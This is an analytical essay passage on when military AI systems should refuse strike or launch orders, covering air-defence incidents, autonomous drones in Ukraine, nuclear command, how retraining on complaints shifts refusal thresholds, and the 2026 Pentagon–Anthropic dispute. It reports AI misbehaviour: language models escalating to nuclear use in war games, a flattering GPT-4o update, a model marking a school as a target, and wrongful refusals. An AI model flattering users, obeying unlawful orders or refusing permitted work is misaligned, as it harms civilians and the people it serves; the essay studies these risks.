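The lesson of the Stark also didn't apply to the Vincennes. If holding fire against a real attack leads to 37 deaths, and shooting down a harmless Iraqi jet kills one pilot, R is 1/37. If only lives count, a captain should hold fire only when the jet is at least 97% likely to be harmless. If the contact might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, R is about 8, and the captain should hold fire once the chance that it is an airliner exceeds 11%.

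Even the Stark's captain had reason to wait at first, because Iraqi jets often flew near American ships without attacking. If one approach in 1,000 was an attack, a jet was 99.9% likely to be harmless until it did something unusual. Firing was justified only if an attacker was at least 27 times as likely as a harmless jet to behave that way. A radar lock on the ship might have been enough.

Readying the automatic gun would have harmed nobody if the jet had flown past. A defensive system should therefore have a much looser threshold for preparing to fire, and for firing at an incoming missile, than for firing at an aircraft with people in it. On the Vincennes, changing the threshold would have mattered less than giving the captain the correct altitude, which the ship's computer already had.

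### Patriot and the rarity of real targets

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew, and on 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between those dates, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a radar lock fired at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but injuring nobody.

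A British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile and that the crew had about a minute to decide. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, so the battery received no friendly code. A missing code is weak evidence of an enemy when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy ones. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low error rate, about 1 in 20,000, but two is a high number relative to nine attacks.

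Failing to fire can also kill many people. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Mistakenly shooting down a Tornado would kill its crew of two, so R is 1/14 and the battery should fire unless the target is at least 93% likely to be harmless. But missile attacks were rare, with some 4,600 friendly sorties for each one, so even with this low threshold, the radar evidence would have to be about 325 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft to justify firing.

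The Army tried to put people back in control by having crews keep their launchers on standby. This failed on 2 April, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), when a crew saw what looked like an incoming missile and switched its launchers to ready. The system was still in automatic mode and fired by itself. The Defense Science Board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, better links between batteries and the rest of the air-defence network, and more operator control over major actions. The Army later changed Patriot's software, training and procedures. More operator control reduces the risk to friendly pilots, but it delays the response when the target really is a missile.

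### Planned and fleeting strikes

Suppose that destroying an ammunition store would save two lives over the next month, and that hitting the wrong building would kill 20 civilians. If the store is in a warehouse, refusing to strike today usually means striking tomorrow. A day's delay loses about 0.07 lives, so R is 300 and the system should refuse when the chance of error exceeds 0.3%. If the ammunition is on a truck about to disappear into a city, refusing loses both lives. R falls to 10, and the threshold rises to 9%.

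A system planning the warehouse strike should rarely need to refuse on its own, because it has hours to ask a human. In the truck case, a human may have only minutes to answer, and a drone out of contact can't ask.

A drone out of contact also has to rely on an order that may be out of date. If civilians have a 1% chance of arriving near the target each minute, the chance that some have arrived after ten minutes is 9.6%. That is just over the 9% threshold, so a drone with no fresh view of the target should turn back. Commanders could enforce this by writing an expiry time into each order. A clear camera view can replace the old information, but only if the software can recognise civilians as well as trucks.

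### Reports of autonomous strikes in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both jam radio links heavily, so drones that don't need a link are attractive. Their usual solution is last-mile autonomy. As Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains, an operator chooses the target and software guides the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. The drone then hits only seconds after the human decision. Two reports published in 2026 describe drones that instead chose their own targets.

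The better-documented report concerns a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times investigated the strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas, and transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in drones of this type. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, and that its code showed which kinds of target the software was trained to attack. They believe an operator sent the drone towards a petrol station and the software then selected a target there, probably propane tanks. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building.

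This is good evidence that Russia is testing such weapons, but weaker evidence about this particular strike. The specialists who examined the wreckage were Ukrainian, and the reporters photographed computers from two other drones that hadn't exploded. A missing antenna proves little by itself because a drone can follow a programmed route, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The case therefore depends mainly on the code. Rzeczpospolita also reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington think tank, said this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone if the findings are confirmed. Hindustan Times leaves out that condition.

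The other report is much less certain. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their links near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and attacked without further human input. Kokhanovskyy said they had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". But the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe reports that he wasn't at the test, and that the military used piloted drones to assess the results afterwards. Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

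If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the test probably went beyond Ukraine's rules. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of humans, though officials have discussed relaxing the ban. Meduza reports that Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, with no deaths reported so far. Ukraine's defence ministry says a human decides whether to use AI guidance. That could be true of all these tests, since a human decided to launch the drones, but launching a drone into an area gives a person much less control than choosing its target.

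Neither report describes a check that could have made a drone refuse. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they found in the area, which would include a wounded soldier or a farmer. A designer can limit that danger by choosing an area without civilians, which makes a petrol station in a city a very poor choice. Military specialists quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warn that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

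### Petrov and the false alarm

With nuclear weapons, either error could start a war that kills tens of millions of people. A system could launch on a false alarm, or an enemy could attack because it foresaw that the system would fail to launch when properly ordered.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new satellite system. Ground radar also showed no missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

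Petrov had no missiles to launch and nobody had ordered him to launch any, though he is sometimes described as having refused. His decision was closer to using the base rate to correct a machine's probability estimate. If a real attack began on one night in 100,000, and the satellites gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000, about 99% of alarms would be false even if the satellites never missed an attack. With a second, independent sensor that was just as reliable, about 9% of alarms from both sensors together would still be false.

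That is far too much doubt to justify launching before the incoming missiles land. Suppose launching on a false alarm would kill 100 million people, and waiting during a real attack would cause only 100,000 more deaths than launching at once, because submarines could still retaliate later. R is then 1,000, and the chance of a false alarm would have to be below 0.1%. Both death tolls are guesses, but the toll from waiting would have to be about 100 times higher before even a double alarm justified launching.

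### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an American major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him, saying that launch officers didn't need to know the answer. The usual checks on whether an order is authentic and lawful don't answer his question, because a president who had lost his mind could still send a genuine code, and the order might even be lawful on its face.

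*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) shows that the code doesn't even prove that the president sent the order. The military holds the launch authorization codes, so officers like Blair couldn't distinguish the president's order from one sent by someone else with access to the codes. In 1973, his crew prepared to launch during an alert, unaware that senior officials had ordered the alert while President Nixon slept.

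Only the president can order a launch. In Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes to decide after a briefing on an incoming attack, and crews receive the order within another three. The defence secretary has no formal power to confirm or block the order. But at the Senate hearing where Feaver testified, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, said that officers' duty to refuse illegal orders applies to nuclear orders too. When asked what would happen if he objected and the president insisted, he said he didn't know.

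A launch crew has almost no basis for such a refusal. According to Blair, the order is about half the length of a tweet and contains a time, a choice of war plan and the necessary codes. It gives no reasons. An AI system in the crew's position would have the same problem, however well it understood the law. Any useful judgment about legality has to be made earlier, when the president and advisers discuss the facts, or when military lawyers review the war plans in advance.

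### Whether doubt about launching weakens deterrence

A machine that might refuse to retaliate, such as one with Grimal and Pollard's revenge filter, could invite a nuclear attack. Blair's instructors made a similar argument about people, telling trainees that their willingness to turn the launch keys was crucial to deterrence.

Jackson, Tannenwald and colleagues, in *Policy Roundtable*, describe a related dispute over whether other officials should have to approve a president's launch order. Two contributors, Rachel Whitlark and Brendan Green, argue that requiring approval would tilt the system too far towards "never". They say it would slow decisions and could compromise secrecy, and Whitlark adds that it might weaken American promises to defend allies. A machine with a veto could have the same effects, and an enemy might also try to hack it or feed it false data.

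These are good reasons not to let a machine veto retaliation after a confirmed nuclear attack, but weaker reasons not to let it veto a nuclear first strike. An enemy deciding whether to attack American cities would gain little from knowing that a machine might block an unprovoked launch. A veto on first strikes would mainly weaken deterrence of non-nuclear attacks on allies, some of which the United States threatens to answer with nuclear weapons. Another contributor, John Harvey, thinks that threat is valuable, while Tannenwald and Jon Wolfsthal think it makes war by miscalculation more likely.

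Even a small chance of refusal has to be weighed against tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose that keeping missiles ready to launch on warning causes an accidental nuclear war once in 10,000 years on average. If an accidental war and a deliberate one would be equally deadly, giving up launch on warning is worthwhile unless it raises the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 1 in 10,000.

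### Who acts if the president can't

Governments have also had to decide what happens when communication links in nuclear command break. Blair reports that every US president from Eisenhower to Reagan kept some form of pre-delegation to senior officers, and that the Clinton administration ended it in about 1993. Each British prime minister writes a secret letter telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Under both arrangements, a person makes the decision, either in advance or on the spot.

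Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons as they adopt AI. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join that statement or the 2022 commitments.

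These are political statements, not treaties, and a new administration can replace a policy review. The defence authorization act for 2025 gives the American position somewhat firmer support by making it US policy that AI shouldn't weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. None of these statements specifies how much a human may rely on a machine's warning. They were written mainly to stop machines from launching weapons, so a machine that could block a president's order might satisfy that aim and still take the decision away from a human.

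### Payne's war games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave as leaders in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the heads of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

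Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. In games with a deadline, it used them in all eight, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the game randomly escalated to all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself, but the main text repeatedly says it did not.

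GPT-5.2's defeats give the deterrence argument some support. In games without a deadline, its opponents learned that it would hold back and kept escalating even when it had more nuclear weapons. But Payne tested models only against other models, in scenarios that rewarded winning territory. The games with deadlines also had different stories, which might explain part of the change. Nobody gave the models orders, so the games can't show how often a model would refuse an order to launch. Payne also says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

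Testers have reason to vary the deadline, because a model that refuses an unlawful strike when it has all day might obey the same order when told that the target will escape in five minutes. Keeping the threshold in separate software would help only if the model's probability estimates didn't also change with the deadline.

### Illustrative thresholds

The cost ratios, times and defaults in this table are assumptions for illustration. Most of the ratios come from the examples above.

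| Mission | Cost ratio (R) | Refuse if the chance of error exceeds | Time to ask a human | Default if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence: incoming missile** | 0.07 | 93% | Seconds | Fire |
| **Defence: aircraft that may be an airliner** | 8 | 11% | A few minutes | Apply the threshold |
| **Offence: planned strike on a building** | 300 | 0.3% | Hours or days | Return without striking |
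| **Offence: fleeting target** | 10 | 9% | Minutes at most | Apply the threshold until the order expires, then return |
| **Nuclear: launch on warning** | 1,000 | 0.1% | About seven minutes | Don't launch |

The defaults differ partly because waiting is more dangerous in some missions than in others. A drone that returns without firing its missile can fly again the next day, but a ship that waits for its communications link to return may be hit first. The nuclear default covers only launch on warning. The table omits retaliation after a confirmed attack because its ratio depends on how much deterrence a refusal would destroy, which nobody knows.

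Commanders would have a reason to call an attack defensive, since that could raise the threshold from 0.3% to 93%. A drone escorting a convoy might receive a "defensive" order to destroy a house from which someone could fire next week. The system should therefore ignore the label on the order and choose the threshold from facts it can check, such as whether a missile is in flight and how soon it will hit.

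## How unequal reporting of errors moves the threshold

A threshold that suits the mission can still move after the system enters service, because people are much more likely to report a wrongful refusal than an unlawful order carried out. When a drone refuses an order, the commander knows at once and can complain. When it carries out an unlawful order, the people best placed to report the error may be dead, and other witnesses may live where investigators can't go. If developers retrain the system on reported errors, it will learn mostly from complaints about refusals, and the threshold can shift so that it refuses fewer orders, even though no one decided it should.

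### What retraining does to the cost ratio

Suppose developers retrain the system to minimise the harm from reported errors, and keep the intended cost ratio, R. Let c be the chance that someone reports a wrongful compliance, and f the chance that someone reports a wrongful refusal. For an order with a probability p of being unlawful, obeying adds p × R × c to the expected reported harm, and refusing adds (1 − p) × f. The system therefore learns to refuse when

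p × R × c > (1 − p) × f.

This is the break-even rule with a different cost ratio:

effective R = R × c/f.

The threshold moves only if one kind of error is more likely to be reported than the other. If people reported 10% of each kind, the system would learn slowly but would settle at the right threshold.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 orders, of which 20 are unlawful, with a d' of 2 and an intended R of 10. The last column gives the true harm, measured in wrongful refusals. The reporting rates are assumptions.

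| Wrongful refusals reported | Wrongful strikes reported | Effective R | Lawful orders refused | Unlawful orders obeyed | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal rates** | **Equal rates** | 10 | 36 | 8 | 119 |
| **90%** | **10%** | 1.1 | 2 | 16 | 165 |
| **90%** | **2%** | 0.2 | 0 | 19 | 191 |
| **1%** | **10%** | 100 | 255 | 2 | 272 |

In the second row, the refusal threshold rises from 9% to 47%, and the system obeys about twice as many unlawful orders. But the system looks better in the reports. Before retraining, developers hear of about 32 wrongful refusals and one wrongful strike per 1,000 orders; afterwards, they hear of about two of each. When these errors are weighted by the intended ratio, the reported harm falls from 40 to 18, while the true harm rises by more than a third.

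Commanders may also report correct refusals as errors. If they reported half of them, the effective ratio in the second row would fall to about 0.6. If they reported all of them, the system would learn never to refuse.

### Strikes that the record misses

The best field evidence of undercounting comes from the American-led air war against Islamic State (ISIS). For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of 103 air strikes in three areas of northern Iraq and interviewed survivors and witnesses. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

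Khan later told Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, that the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 civilian deaths in the sample (*Counting the Uncounted*, 2017). Iraqi aircraft may have caused some of those deaths, but the coalition hadn't acknowledged any of the 21 deaths from strikes within 50 metres of a location in its own logs.

The study doesn't measure how often unlawful orders go unnoticed, because the law permits some civilian deaths and many of these strikes may have been lawful. If a military found only one in 31 of its wrongful strikes, the effective ratio in the example would be about 0.4, and the system would obey 19 of the 20 unlawful orders.

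Basim Razzo's case shows how an error can enter the record as a success. In September 2015 the coalition bombed his house and his brother's in Mosul, killing four members of the family, and posted a video describing the target as a car-bomb factory. Razzo survived and took a nine-page dossier to the US embassy in Baghdad. When Khan and Gopal asked about the strike, a coalition officer said the log contained nothing for that date. Until they raised the case, the coalition had counted the dead as ISIS. Developers who trained a system on such records would be teaching it that bombing the Razzos was correct compliance.

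Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, argued that outside critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. The coalition had intelligence and drone footage that the critics lacked. But it didn't routinely send investigators to the sites, and its footage had not revealed the women living in Razzo's house. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the American air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth required both views. Harrigian's answer is more convincing than Townsend's, because each side had evidence the other couldn't get.

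Other counts suggest that detection varies a great deal. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the military counted 1,417 civilian deaths from air strikes in the war against ISIS and dismissed many other allegations with little evaluation. In Yemen, the Pentagon acknowledged as few as 13 civilian deaths during President Trump's first term, while Airwars estimated 76 to 154, according to The Intercept (2021). The official figure is 8% to 17% of that estimate, so 10% is a plausible detection rate for the example.

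The Pentagon found a larger share of the civilian deaths from its 2025 campaign in Yemen, though it took about 16 months. Associated Press' *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen in 2025, Pentagon finds* (2026) reports that a review attributed 153 civilian deaths to three strikes in April 2025. The Yemen Data Project counts at least 238 (Turse, *Total Whitewash*, 2026), so the review found up to 64% of the deaths. But nearly all of the 153 died in two strikes, 80 at a port and 68 at a migrant detention centre, which leaves about five for the third. Another 15 attacks were still under review. If all 15 harmed civilians, the Pentagon had confirmed only three incidents out of 18. Investigators could miss an attack that kills two villagers beside a truck much more easily than one that sets a port on fire.

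More investigators wouldn't help if the military's categories keep an error from being counted. Officials told Turse that the same review counted no civilians among the dead in American strikes on suspected drug boats, which killed more than 120 people in 2025. Turse calls the dead civilians, but the administration calls them "narcoterrorists". As long as the military classifies everyone aboard as a legitimate target, its data can't include any boat strike as wrongful compliance.

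### The civilian-harm offices

In 2022 the Pentagon set up a programme to reduce civilian harm and investigate reports of it. By the start of the war with Iran, its staff had fallen from just under 200 to about two dozen, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command had 16 of these staff and said it needed at least nine, but it was left with one.

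The programme's main centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to an unreleased Pentagon document cited in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials said the remaining staff couldn't investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that when Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which runs the boat strikes, the command replied that it had no infrastructure for such reports.

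Cuts like these lower the chance of finding a wrongful strike, but commanders can still complain about refusals. If detection fell from 10% to 2%, the example would move from the second row of the table to the third, where the check stops only one unlawful order in 20.

Commanders are not to blame for this. Early in 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked them to choose between cutting 65% of the programme's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Commanders evidently valued these staff even though some of them had argued against proposed strikes. The Army's civilian leadership, by contrast, favoured abolition. Honest complaints about real wrongful refusals are enough to move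 the threshold, even if no commander wants unlawful strikes.

### How the feedback reaches the model

Even a diligent military can't learn whether the AI was right about every order. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) discusses a similar difficulty with bail. A court can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. With drones, the facts may be missing whether the AI refuses or obeys, because nobody sees what a refused missile would have hit, and a strike may bury the evidence of who was there. The commander's complaint may be the only judgment anyone records about a refusal, and developers could mistake it for proof that the refusal was wrong.

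Training on approval can change a model quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company believed that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed by weakening another signal that limited flattery. A commander's rating could outweigh a legal safeguard in the same way, although flattery is a different fault from obeying an unlawful order.

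EdgeRunner's study of military chatbots is a closer parallel, because it measured refusals but not compliance with unlawful orders. For developers who rely only on such a test, c and the effective cost ratio are both zero.

Bureaucracies also tend to document delays more carefully than hasty decisions. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on getting counter-drone equipment to troops. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that every rejected request must go to a central task force with a signed explanation, and that commanders must count delay as a risk. The memo concerns human approvals and doesn't change the rules for using the equipment. But if a military applied the same procedure to an AI system's refusals, it would have a signed record of every refusal and no record of most wrongful strikes.

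### When scandal pushes the other way

A wrongful strike that causes a public scandal can count for far more than one that is routinely reported. Suppose that of every 100 wrongful strikes, 90 stay hidden, nine lead to routine reports and one causes a scandal. If commanders report 90% of wrongful refusals, the scandal would need about 81 times the weight of a routine report to restore the effective ratio to 10. A disaster like Minab could carry that much weight, and any more would make the threshold stricter than intended.

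Minab has brought real pressure but slow results, and the reports cited here do not show that anyone tightened a targeting threshold. In June 2026 a Senate committee voted to withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until it received several overdue documents, including the Minab investigation, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). In April the Pentagon's policy chief had proposed rebuilding the civilian-harm programme with 70 full-time staff, and in August ProPublica reported that a partial revival could come soon. Yet *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September a group the United States had co-founded met to discuss protecting civilians, and the United States sent no delegation.

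Gopal thought the air war in Iraq had the opposite problem. To him, there appeared to be "no consequences for getting it wrong", and so no incentive to get it right.

Complaints about refusals will probably outweigh scandal when strikes are frequent, small and remote, and the commander sees each refusal, as when a drone hunts trucks in an area closed to reporters. Scandal will probably matter more when one strike kills many people, fragments or video identify the attacker, and a legislature or ally can impose a penalty. Those conditions are more likely in planned attacks on buildings in cities.

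The threshold can also become too strict without a scandal. Staff may never notice that a decision aid has left a target off its list. In the last row of the table, staff notice only 1% of wrongful refusals, so the effective ratio rises to 100. On these numbers, the resulting threshold leads to more harm than the 200 units that obeying every order would do.

Failure to carry out a lawful strike rarely leads to an inquiry, but failure to defend can, as it did after the attack on USS Stark. Public blame depends on the most recent disaster, so it may loosen a ship's threshold for firing in the same year that it tightens an aircraft's.

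### Holding the threshold in place

The best remedy is to look for wrongful strikes instead of waiting for reports. At the intended threshold, the example system obeys about 953 orders, eight of them unlawful. Reviewing 125 of those orders at random would find about one unlawful order, while reviewing the 125 that came closest to refusal, with estimated risks between 2% and 9%, would find about five. The military should also review a random tenth of the other 828, because some unlawful orders will have received low risk estimates. Each error found in that sample counts as ten, because only a tenth of those orders were reviewed.

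Reviewers need evidence beyond the strike's own video, including site visits and interviews where possible. A military can estimate how many wrongful strikes reviewers miss by having two teams investigate the same strikes independently. If one team finds 20 wrongful strikes, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists, the first team found a third of the second team's cases. This suggests that its 20 cases are about a third of all the wrongful strikes, for a true total of about 60. If both teams rely on the same footage, they will miss the same cases, and the estimate will be too low.

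The military should log every refusal with its outcome, and record a commander's complaint as a claim rather than as an established error. Someone outside the unit should decide whether the refusal was wrong before developers train on it. Auditors can re-examine a sample of those decisions without seeing what the commander wrote.

In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would create a programme to track AI incidents across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not yet debated its own version. The programme would help with logging, but it would have the same bias as the complaints if it relied on volunteered reports.

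The military should also put the intended cost ratio in writing, so that nobody can change it by retraining. Developers can correct for uneven reporting by dividing each error's weight by its chance of detection. With R at 10, a wrongful strike found 10% of the time would count as 100, and a wrongful refusal reported 90% of the time as 1.1. The correction depends heavily on the detection estimate. If reviewers actually found only 3% of wrongful strikes, the corrected ratio would be about 3 instead of 10. An auditor can check the result from the threshold itself, because a system that refuses when the probability of a wrongful strike is above t has a cost ratio of 1/t − 1. If the document specifies 10 but the system refuses only above 47%, its ratio is about 1.1, and someone has to explain the difference.

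Every new version should also take the same secret test of matched lawful and unlawful orders. In the example, drift raises the share of unlawful orders obeyed from 42% to 81%, which even 100 pairs would be enough to detect. Gradual change is harder to detect. If ten updates each cut the effective ratio by a fifth, it would fall from 10 to 1.1, but the share of unlawful orders obeyed would rise by only about four percentage points per update. Testers should therefore compare each version with both its predecessor and the version the military originally approved.

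These tests have to keep pace with releases, because within a year Claude became far more ready to mark targets, and a change of supplier could shift the threshold overnight. The House bill would also speed up the deployment of AI models across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. A military that approves models faster will need to have the matched test ready before each model arrives, and will need the power to hold back any version that fails.

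## Who sets the threshold

Someone has to choose the intended cost ratio, sign it and hold back any version of the system that fails its test. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether the company that makes an AI model may limit what armed forces do with it. The dispute ran together three different powers:

- **Choosing permitted uses** means deciding which jobs a system may do at all, such as selecting targets without a human.
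- **Setting the threshold** means deciding how much doubt stops the system within those jobs.
- **Changing the threshold in the field** includes overriding a refusal during an operation.

A contract can settle permitted uses without setting the threshold for refusal. If the Pentagon may use a drone for "all lawful purposes", the drone still needs a rule for whether to refuse a strike with a 30% chance of being unlawful. Likewise, a ban on autonomous weapons doesn't limit how often a decision aid leaves a target off its list.

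### From the January memo to the blacklisting

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts and uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two exclusions.

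On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, telling officials in his AI strategy memo to include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

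In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused and gave a different kind of reason for each exclusion. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where current law permits it. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models weren't reliable enough to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve them.

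The reliability argument depends on whether a model can tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, so a good test could settle it, though no test can settle the argument about surveillance. Later results support Amodei's caution, since Claude Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a target in 22 of 32 trials. But if a future model did well on matched lawful and unlawful orders, this reason for the exclusion would no longer apply, and Anthropic shouldn't be the only judge of whether a model has done well enough.

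The Pentagon's best argument was about control during operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. If so, the arrangement was bad, because an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a supplier's approval. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

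On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said they were "very close".

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had issued the designations under two statutes, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of them. The statute behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But nobody disputed that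 the Pentagon could choose a different supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute covers risks from "any person". The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge thought this statute, too, required malice.

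On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, while other federal agencies may use it.

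The litigation showed that Anthropic had little power over its models once the Pentagon deployed them. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a deployed model. A deployed model stays as it is until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model first. The government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

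The appeals court had a stronger point about the threshold itself. Models learn when to refuse during training, so every developer affects the threshold, even if it never touches the model again. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, which is a fear of wrongful refusal. The evidence that Claude in particular would do this was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. According to Lin's ruling, that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. That doesn't reveal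 much about how the government version would behave in battle.

The ruling also gives developers good reason to fear that their models will refuse too often, but no matching reason to fear that they will obey too readily. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the court's reading of the statute could reach other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military requirements. Like commanders' complaints about refusals, this pushes developers to build models that refuse fewer orders, both lawful and unlawful.

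### Terms that other developers accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to supply models for classified military networks. OpenAI signed on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI says the contract also rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions.

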